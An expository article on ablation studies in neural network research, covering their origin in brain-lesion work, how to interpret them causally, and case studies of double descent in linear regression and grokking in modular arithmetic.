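# Ablation studies for isolating causes in deep networks: from puzzling phenomena to small reproductions

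## What an ablation is and what it can show

An ablation study removes or neutralises one part of a system to learn what that part contributes. In neural network research, the part may be an ingredient of training, such as one type of data, or a piece of the trained network. Developers run ablations to find out which components of a new method improve its performance. Other researchers use them to explain the unexpected behaviour that networks often show, removing suspected causes one at a time. They often work in a toy reproduction, a small, controlled model or task in which the same behaviour appears.

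### How networks learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using its own parameters. A deep network has many layers. Training begins with random parameters. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters over many small steps so that the loss falls. In its simplest form each step is

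θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and uses one step size for all parameters. Adam, another common optimizer, rescales each parameter's step based on that parameter's recent gradients.

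A network can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so researchers hold some data back and report the error on it, called the test error, alongside the training error. Regularization means measures meant to lower test error, mostly by making it harder for the network to fit chance patterns in its training data. For example, weight decay pulls all parameters towards zero during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original parameters and trains only a small added update. The update's "rank" sets how many directions it can use.

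Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, a head computes a raw score, or logit, for every position it can draw on. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. At the end of the network, softmax also turns one logit per possible next token into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is easy to work with, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each. As Huang explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), each layer joins the outputs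 of its heads end to end, mixes them using another set of parameters, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream.

### From brain lesions to neural networks

Ablation comes from brain research. In the late eighteenth century, Franz Gall proposed that traits and abilities such as language are located in separate regions of the brain, and that bumps on the skull reveal them. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested the idea by cutting out parts of animals' brains. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, while animals without a cerebrum lost motor function and judgment. Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the cerebrum. But his instruments were too crude for precise lesions, and imprecise lesions would make even a well-localised function look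 diffuse.

Gall was not persuaded. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive*, he asked how anyone could be certain that an ablation affects only the part removed. He also denied that losing a function after damage to one part shows that this part alone is responsible for it. Both objections apply directly to neural networks.

Lesions in human patients later became a standard source of evidence. The best-known case is H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after surgery that removed mainly his hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* treats such cases as causal evidence but classes them as quasi-experiments, because earlier strokes or impairments may explain part of a patient's deficit.

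Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term into computing in a tutorial on speech recognition published in 1975. Engineers knew what each of the many components in their speech systems did, but not how much it added to overall performance, and removing it was a way to measure that. The approach needs a system that degrades gracefully. If the program crashes without a component, the experimenter learns little, and replacing the component with a cruder one is a better test. Such replacements also count as ablations in present usage. For example, the instructions in *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems plan ablations, include changing a part as well as removing it.

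The word now covers two easily confused experiments. A *training ablation* retrains the network with one ingredient removed or changed, such as a property of the data, the optimizer, a regularizer or a part of the architecture. *AutoAblation*, by Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues, automates such studies. A *component ablation* disables part of an already trained network, such as an attention head, and measures the change in behaviour. This is more like a brain lesion than a training ablation is, but it was less familiar in machine learning in 2018, when *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* contrasted the neuroscientist's practice with the field's habit of changing a network's structure or implementation. Meyes, Lu and colleagues ablated parts of two very different image-recognition networks in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) and judged the method a feasible way to study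 what such networks represent.

Training ablations help explain why a network turned out as it did, while component ablations test what the finished network relies on. Weight decay can't be removed from a trained network, because it acted during training and left no separate component behind. A trained network may also depend heavily on one attention head, even though a network trained without that head might learn the same task another way. Component ablations take far less compute because they need no new training, but their results depend on what value replaces the missing component and on self-repair, in which other components compensate for the loss.

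### From a puzzle to a tested cause

Researchers investigating a puzzling behaviour first define it as something measurable, so that a later experiment can show whether it has disappeared. They then try to reproduce it in a small model that trains in minutes, because they can run hundreds of variations on it, compared with perhaps two or three on a large model. Next they list candidate causes, including dull ones such as a bug or an unlucky learning rate, and remove each in turn while holding everything else fixed. If removing one makes the effect vanish, they add that suspected cause to a set-up that does not show the effect and see whether the effect appears. Finally, they test the explanation in the original system, because the effect may have a different cause there than in the small model.

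Neural networks suit this kind of work unusually well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the ingredients of training are all explicit and measurable, which makes experiments easy to design and replicate. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) adds that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable inside a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. It also observes that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because we can write out all of its arithmetic. But we still lack an account at a level that a person can follow, and ablations help us choose between candidate accounts.

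### What removing a cause can establish

Suppose that networks trained on repetitive text show some odd behaviour more often than others. Repetition may cause the behaviour, or repetitive datasets may tend to be small, and their small size may cause it. Observation alone cannot separate these explanations, but an intervention can. The researcher sets the amount of repetition directly, keeps the size of the dataset the same, and trains again.

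*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using Judea Pearl's three-level ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in some layer predicts refusal, that is an association, which shows only that the layer carries information about refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, that is an effect of intervention, established for the prompts and the change that the researchers tried. A counterfactual claim is about a single past case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt it had answered. Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. An ablation belongs on the middle level, so it does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal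 or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack.

Published work often claims more than this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on reverse-engineering trained networks. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its measurements would identify one causal explanation. Instead, the papers commonly relied on the measurements themselves, including ablation effects. The sample was small and hand-picked. A second audit of 30 papers had similar results, although some of its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

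Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea of cause used in ablation studies to David Hume, who wrote that, for a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". The philosopher David Lewis later split this dependence into two conditions, that the effect occurs when the cause is present and that it does not occur when the cause is absent. Researchers test these conditions separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

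A component or training ingredient is sufficient for a behaviour only relative to a fixed set-up, because nothing in a network acts alone. To test whether a component is sufficient, researchers usually take a run in which the behaviour is absent, insert the component's activity from a run in which the behaviour is present, and check whether the behaviour returns. For a training ingredient, they add it to a recipe that did not produce the effect. The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats Kenneth Rothman's example of cholera, in which drinking contaminated water is not sufficient for the disease, since other factors must also be present, but is necessary if every combination of factors that leads to cholera includes it.

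### When causes combine

Most problems with removing one factor at a time come from *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on whether another is present. For example, suppose an effect has size 10 when factors A and B are both in the training recipe, and size 0 when neither is.

| Ingredients present | Effect if both are needed | Effect if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
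| A only | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, removing A from the full recipe takes away 10 points, and so does removing B. Both measurements are correct, but the drops can't be read as each ingredient's share of the credit, because they add up to 20 points and the total effect is only 10.

In the right-hand column, removing A changes nothing because B still produces the whole effect, and removing B changes nothing because A does the same. Ablating one ingredient at a time therefore makes both look irrelevant, although removing both would eliminate the effect. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that it leads interpretability researchers to miss causes systematically. Only removing both at once, or adding each one to a recipe that has neither, reveals the causes.

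Both errors occur in medicine. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) discusses estimates of the percentage of disease that would disappear if a given risk factor did. The percentages for individual factors usually add up to more than 100, since the same heart attack can be attributed to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing up causation among factors that act together is meaningless. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows how the opposite error can occur. When people acquire more than one sufficient cause of a disease, a study can underestimate the effect of a true cause or even make it look harmless.

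The interaction in the table is the effect with both ingredients, minus the effect with A only, minus the effect with B only, plus the effect with neither. It is +10 when both ingredients are needed and −10 when either suffices, and it would be 0 if their effects simply added. Computing it requires all four conditions. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten ingredients would require 1,024 training runs, which is feasible for a toy model but not for a large language model.

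Some researchers prefer to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each factor's share is the change in the outcome when that factor is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. The shares always sum to the total effect. In the example, A and B get 5 each in *both* columns, so the shares don't show whether two ingredients need each other or can substitute for each other. The full table is therefore the better report when it is feasible to fill in.

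Removing one part at a time can give misleading results even in a tiny network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a compact network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. They then disabled every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. Yet silencing neuron 0 entirely, which removed all 11 of its connections, including that loop, had little effect on the score. Evidently, losing the loop did harm only while the rest of the neuron still worked. When they disabled neurons in many combinations and computed Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orderings, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential neuron.

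### Seeds, controls and settings

An ablation compares two conditions, and the comparison is informative only if they differ in nothing but the ablated factor. Chance is the first thing to rule out. A "random seed" determines the random numbers used in training, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can produce different results. If five ordinary runs produce effects of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, a single ablated run that produces 8 does not show that the ablation changed the effect. Each condition needs runs with several seeds, and the difference between conditions has to be distinguishable from the variation within them.

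A *confound* is something else that changed along with the ablated factor and could explain the result. For example, removing a category of training data also makes the dataset smaller, and removing a layer also reduces the number of parameters. A control condition makes only the incidental change, by deleting the same amount of text at random or removing the same number of parameters elsewhere in the network. The learning rate can also be a confound, because a value chosen for the full recipe may suit the ablated one badly, so a fair comparison retunes it for each condition.

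Component ablations need their own controls because almost any damage to a network changes something. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) includes a negative control. Its procedure removes a particular pattern of internal activity from several language models, and also from a model where the pattern had failed an earlier validation test. If removing the rejected pattern also changed the behaviour, the procedure would be disturbing the model in some general way.

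Huang's study of GPT-2 small illustrates how much such checks can matter. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose removal hurt performance most, then measured the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The heads therefore matter for the task, but it is much less clear that they matter for copying in particular. Removing them also hurt the model on arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was too small to distinguish reliably from what random heads produce. The evidence for an effect specific to copying was even weaker in a larger rerun.

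Huang found the effects by tracking the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy could not have shown the damage to arithmetic, because GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly even when intact. On the copying task, the intact model scored 99.5%, and removing a head could make it much less confident without changing any of its answers.

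## Double descent reproduced in linear regression

Statistics textbooks describe a trade-off in choosing the size of a model. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in the data, an error called bias. A model with too many also fits chance patterns, so its predictions change considerably from one training sample to another, which is called variance. Test error should therefore fall and then rise as models grow. Yet many large neural networks predict new examples better than smaller ones do, even though they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

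Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that both patterns belong to a single curve, which they called double descent. As the model grows, test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. One experiment trained two-layer networks, with the first layer fixed at random values, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With 10,000 random features, the model fitted the training images but could not classify new ones. With more features, it outperformed the best of the smaller models.

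Other researchers had seen the peak long before. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments on artificial data that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989. Opper and colleagues followed with a theoretical result in 1990, and Duin showed similar curves on real data in 2000. All of them used a form of linear regression. Some other methods show no peak, including the linear support vector machine, another simple classifier, in Duin's experiments.

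Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the peak in test error in deep networks, including image classifiers and transformers that translate text. Its position depends on the training procedure as well as the number of parameters. They define a procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Longer training raises that number, and they found that test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single training run. More data can also make a model perform worse, because it moves the peak towards larger models. On one translation task, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the peak appears when developers use neither early stopping nor regularization, which is one reason to doubt that it matters much in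 practice.

### The same peak without a neural network

Ordinary linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each feature of an example by a parameter and adding up the results. In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used it to reproduce double descent. Linear regression has no layers, no nonlinearity and no features that change during training, so a peak can occur without any of them. It is also simple enough that its prediction error has an exact formula, which the researchers used to decide what to ablate.

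Suppose there are N training examples with D features each. The features form a table X with one row per example, and the targets form a column Y. The model has one parameter per feature, so the number of parameters P equals D and the threshold lies at N = D. Double descent depends on the ratio of P to N. Changing P would mean changing the features, so Schaeffer and colleagues vary N instead.

With more examples than parameters, no setting of the parameters fits every example in general, and the method picks the one with the smallest squared training error:

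β_fit = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

With fewer examples than parameters, infinitely many settings fit the training data perfectly. The method then picks the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero:

β_fit = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

Let β* be the parameters of the linear model with the lowest test error. The training targets are then Y = Xβ* + E, where the residuals E are the errors this model makes on the training data. These errors may come from random noise, a nonlinear relationship, or a missing feature. This decomposition requires no assumptions about the data.

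The last ingredient is the singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ, which breaks any table of numbers into separate patterns called modes. Mode r has three parts. The vector v_r is a direction in feature space, meaning a particular combination of features. The singular value σ_r measures how much the training examples vary along that direction. The vector u_r has one entry per training example and records how that variation is spread over the examples. Both formulas for β_fit reduce to the same expression, VΣ⁺UᵀY, where Σ⁺ replaces every non-zero σ_r with 1/σ_r and leaves the zeros alone. Substituting Xβ* + E for Y gives the variance part of the difference between the fitted model's prediction for a new example x_test and the best linear model's prediction:

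Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x_test · v_r)(u_r · E)

The sum runs over all modes with a non-zero singular value. When there are more examples than parameters (N > D), this sum is the whole difference. When there are fewer, there is also a bias term, x_test · (Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X − I)β*, where I is the identity matrix. N examples can vary in at most N of the D directions, so the fitted model has no information about the rest. For this case, the 2023 paper misprints the algebra with an inverse of XᵀX, which does not exist when N < D. *Double Descent Demystified*, a later version by the same group in ICLR Blogposts, corrects the misprint.

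Each term of the sum multiplies three quantities. The factor 1/σ_r is large when the training examples barely vary along v_r. The *test projection*, x_test · v_r, is how far the new example extends in that direction. The *residual projection*, u_r · E, is how closely the residuals line up with the little variation that the training examples have there. A single mode with made-up numbers shows how they combine:

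| σ_r | Test projection | Residual projection | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 makes the error 100 times larger and the squared error, which test curves usually show, 10,000 times larger. But if either projection is zero, the small singular value adds no error.

### Why the peak sits at the threshold

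The smallest non-zero singular value tends to be lowest at N = D. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by adding examples one at a time. A single example varies in only one direction. A second usually overlaps with the first, so it adds less variation in a new direction. Just before N reaches D, only one direction remains unexplored, and the next example is unlikely to extend far enough in that direction to avoid creating a small singular value. Further examples add variation in every direction, so the smallest singular value rises again. The precise argument uses the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the singular values of large random matrices.

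Two features are enough to show the smallest nonzero singular value falling and then rising as examples are added. With the example (1, 0) alone, the only nonzero singular value is 1. Adding (1, 0.1) lowers the smallest to about 0.07, and then adding (0, 1) raises it back to about 1. With only the first two examples, the model must estimate the second feature's effect from a difference of 0.1 in that feature, so an error of 0.1 in one target shifts the estimate by 1.

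The group also fitted polynomials, which let them make the model larger by raising P while the data stayed the same, rather than by varying N. They raised the number of terms from 1 to 200 on data from the curve y = 2x + cos(25x), and the error peaked in the same way. Near the threshold, the fitted curve passed through every training point but swung wildly in between. With many more terms, it still passed through every point, but the preference for small parameters made it swing less.

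This explains why error peaks at the threshold and falls on either side, but not why a very large model should predict well. Far from the threshold, most of the remaining error comes from the bias term, which depends on whether the training data covers the directions that matter for prediction. The ICLR Blogposts version explicitly defines double descent as only the divergence at the threshold, and the title of the group's 2023 workshop paper, *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, reflects this narrower claim.

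### Removing one factor at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on a synthetic dataset and three real ones, chosen because they were easy to obtain: California Housing, Diabetes, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) Life Expectancy data. Test error spiked at N = D in all four. On the real datasets, they also confirmed that the smallest non-zero singular value was lowest near N = D. They then ran three ablations, each over the full range of N.

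To remove the small singular values, they set every σ below a cutoff to zero, so the fit ignored those directions, and tried several cutoffs. To remove the test projections, they projected each test example onto only the leading modes, which deleted its components along the weak ones, and left the training data and fitted model unchanged. Projecting onto all the modes would have left every term of the sum unchanged. To remove the residuals, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every target with that model's prediction, which made the true relationship exactly linear.

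The 2023 paper reports that each ablation prevented double descent on every dataset. The captions in the later version are slightly more careful. They describe the peak as "diminished or disappears entirely" for the singular-value cutoff and the projected test examples, and as gone when the targets are exactly linear. This difference is expected, because a cutoff can be set too low to remove every harmful mode, whereas exactly linear targets leave no residuals for any mode to amplify.

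The peak therefore requires all three factors and can't be attributed to noisy targets or poorly spread data alone. The formula multiplies the factors, so if any one is zero, the product is zero.

The experiments added less to the algebra than they do in most ablation studies, because the formula is exact for any dataset, so setting a factor to zero had to remove its contribution. But they did show that ordinary datasets contain all three factors at harmful levels, which algebra can't show.

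The group also ran the opposite test, making a factor stronger. Pushing test examples along the weakest modes increased test error. Rearranging the residuals to line up with those modes made test error 10 to 1,000 times larger but left training error unchanged, so the problem can't be detected from training error.

This account may be incomplete even for least-squares regression. In *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, Li and Sonthalia (2024) constructed two simple examples in which the peak occurs while the model has fewer parameters than data points, and earlier explanations don't seem to account for it. They suggest that the peak's location depends on finer properties of the data's singular values and directions.

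### Whether the extra parameters count

A different objection concerns the horizontal axis. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments outside deep learning and argued that they add parameters in two different ways, one after the other. With decision trees, for example, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged them. Adding leaves lets the model fit its training data more closely, while adding trees smooths its predictions. When each is varied separately, the result is an ordinary curve with no second descent. The peak in the original curve occurs where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

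Curth and colleagues show that in linear regression the switch is hidden but happens at the threshold, where the number of features equals the number of examples. Beyond it, the smallest-parameter solution is equivalent to compressing all the features into as many combinations as there are examples and fitting one parameter to each. Extra features improve the combinations without adding fitted parameters. When the researchers fixed the number of combinations and only added features, test error fell steadily. They could move or remove the peak by capping the combinations at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500, instead of the 10,000 reached in the original experiment. They could also produce several peaks by alternating between adding combinations and adding features.

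This fits the singular-value account better than it may seem to, because keeping only the leading combinations discards the directions in which the data vary least, as the cutoff ablation does. The threshold matters because small singular values usually appear there, and a procedure that avoids them can cross it without a spike in test error.

Curth and colleagues then replace the raw parameter count with an *effective* one. Each prediction in these models is a weighted sum of the training targets, and their measure is based on the squares of those weights, averaged over test examples. When error is plotted against this measure, the double descent curves become the traditional U. For linear regression, however, the squared weights for one test example add up to Σ_r (x_test · v_r)²/σ_r², which combines two of the three factors that cause the peak. The peak consists of amplified residuals,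 so it should be expected to disappear when the horizontal axis already measures how strongly the model amplifies them. The result is a good argument that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but a weaker argument that double descent never needed explaining. Curth and colleagues do not analyze deep networks.

### Back to deep networks

The residuals are the easiest factor to manipulate in a deep network, because researchers can replace some of the training labels with random ones. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, did this with a two-layer network trained on 4,000 MNIST images. With no added noise, test error fell steadily as the network grew wider, even past the threshold. With 10% or 20% of labels randomized, test error peaked around the threshold. In the internal representations of wide networks, the closest neighbours of a mislabelled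 image tended to be correctly labelled images of its true class, which suggests that such a network can memorize a wrong label with little effect on anything else.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The error curve had a plateau near the threshold, which became a peak when they added label noise. But they also found peaks without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and in translation, so random labels are not necessary for a peak.

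The linear account allows for a peak without label noise, since residuals can come from any pattern that the model class can't capture. That also makes the account hard to test in a deep network. In linear regression one can fit the best model to the whole dataset and calculate the residuals, but nobody knows the best network of a given size, so such a peak can always be attributed to unmeasured residuals. Nakkiran and colleagues think that similar mechanisms may operate in both settings, but they call the mechanism in deep networks an open question.

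Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared ordinary training, which produces one setting of the parameters, with an approximate Bayesian predictor. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of many settings, weighted by how well each fits the data and how plausible it was before seeing the data. They approximated this by adding random noise to the training steps, collecting predictions along the way, and averaging over eight runs. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels randomized, ordinary SGD produced the usual peak in test loss, but the approximate Bayesian predictor showed no marked peak.

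They then randomized all the labels, so there was nothing to learn. The best strategy in that case is to give each of the ten classes equal probability, which gives a loss of about 2.303. At one width near the threshold, the networks trained with SGD averaged 8.659 because they made confident predictions that were mostly wrong, while the Bayesian average scored 2.303. Both conditions used the same data and architecture, so neither the data nor the architecture makes a peak unavoidable. The size of the peak can also depend strongly on how the predictions are made.

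However, the Bayesian runs differ from ordinary training in their averaging, their injected noise, and their use of a prior that favours parameters close to preset values. A further experiment, with a somewhat different training set-up, helps to separate these factors. Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of networks trained with plain SGD. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 or more networks gave a classification error that fell steadily with width. With fully random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak in loss but did not remove it. Averaging clearly accounts for part of the effect, but it is uncertain whether averaging more networks would have removed the rest of the peak. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not prove that their noisy runs had converged on the true Bayesian answer.

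In linear regression, Bayesian averaging with a Gaussian prior centred on zero is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps small singular values from greatly increasing the error. Schaeffer and colleagues list it as one way to remove the effect of small singular values. This parallel makes it plausible that something like a weak direction also causes the peak in deep networks, but Cheng and Spiegel did not look for one.

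A review by Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, reports rigorous results for linear regression, models with random fixed features and the related kernel methods, but they write that a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive". Schaeffer and colleagues point out that certain infinitely wide networks behave exactly like linear regression on a fixed set of features, so the three-factor formula also applies to them. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that networks of ordinary size learn their own features, and that their optimizers favour some solutions over others in ways the linear formula leaves out. The table X then changes throughout training, and the optimizer helps determine which of its directions end up weak, so an experimenter has no fixed set of singular values to cut off.

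## Grokking reproduced in modular arithmetic

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, stays close to chance on new ones for a long time, and then learns to answer nearly all of them correctly. This late improvement is more extreme than the double descent that Nakkiran and colleagues found within single training runs.

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered the effect in small transformers trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around after 96, as a clock does after 12, so 90 + 10 = 3. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol that gave the network no information about the number's size. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved before step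 100,000 and took almost a million steps to reach the same level.

The delay before generalization depended strongly on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations, when the training set contained 25–30% of the full table, removing one more percentage point made the median time to generalization 40–50% longer. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together. These results leave open what changes inside a network during the long period when training accuracy is at its maximum and test accuracy stays low.

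### An addition circuit made of waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking by working out the algorithm that a trained network uses for addition modulo 113. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

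The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the wrapping-around comes for free. The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates of a and b using the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

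sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network must then score every candidate answer c. Its logit for c is built from

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last layer can do this with fixed weights.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of full turns. Here the angle is k(a+b−c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and does not divide k, this number is whole only if 113 divides a+b−c, meaning c is the right answer.

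A single wave ranks the right answer first, but only narrowly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has an angle of 112/113 of a turn and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4, because two of the other waves are negative there.

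### Removing the key frequencies, or everything else

Periodic patterns in the weights first suggested this algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues tested it with ablations. They rewrote the network's logits for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, set some waves to zero, and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer.

Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the key frequencies, a cosine and a sine for each, raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four networks trained with other random seeds learned different frequencies, three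 or four each, but the ablations affected them in the same way.

The key frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient for the finished network's performance. Edits to the logits are also unusually easy to interpret, since no later component can compensate for them. But these edits don't show why training produced this circuit, or why it took so long.

### Progress behind a flat test curve

To study the delay, Nanda and colleagues applied the same two ablations to snapshots from earlier in training. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls once the circuit begins to work. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the circuit. The two measures divide the run into three phases.

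| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Most of the circuit forms while the test curve is flat. The network gradually stops using memorized answers, even for the examples it has memorized, but what remains of them still adds noise to its predictions on new pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that this noise heavily hampers the general algorithm until cleanup. Test loss drops suddenly at the end of this gradual process, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers.

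Both measures require the key frequencies, which the researchers get from the fully trained network. The measures can explain a jump afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when one will happen. All five seeds finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400 but reached the later phases at different times, so something other than the speed of memorization evidently determines when the network generalizes.

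### Weight decay and efficient circuits

Researchers have proposed four main causes for the delay, and each has an intervention in its favour.

| Proposed cause | Why generalization comes late | Supporting intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay acting on circuits of unequal efficiency | It takes time to replace memorized answers with a cheaper general rule | Removing weight decay, or shrinking the dataset after grokking |
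| Large weight norm | The network fits the data with weights too large to generalize | Changing the size of the initial weights |
| Lazy training | The network first fits the data with the features it started with | Rescaling the network's output |
| Runaway logits and rounding | Growth in the logits crowds out useful learning and eventually stops it | Changing the softmax, its precision or the optimizer |

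Nanda and colleagues favoured weight decay as the explanation for grokking. The same transformer never grokked when they trained it without weight decay. Grokking took roughly 3,000 epochs with weight decay at three times the usual strength and 20,000 at 0.3 times (one passage of the paper swaps these two numbers). The network also grokked when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but not when they replaced it with a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters.

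Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so a network that answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. That usually requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. The theory assumes that the network contains a memorizing circuit and a general one, and that the general circuit is more *efficient*, meaning it produces equally large logits from smaller parameters. If gradient descent also learns the general circuit more slowly, the network memorizes first, and weight decay then shifts it toward the general circuit.

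"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested its explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table was right on every input, the other only on the training inputs, and gradient descent learned how much weight to give each. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell immediately. The simulation shows that these two conditions are enough to produce a delay, but since the researchers put both tables in by hand, it is no evidence that real networks contain such circuits.

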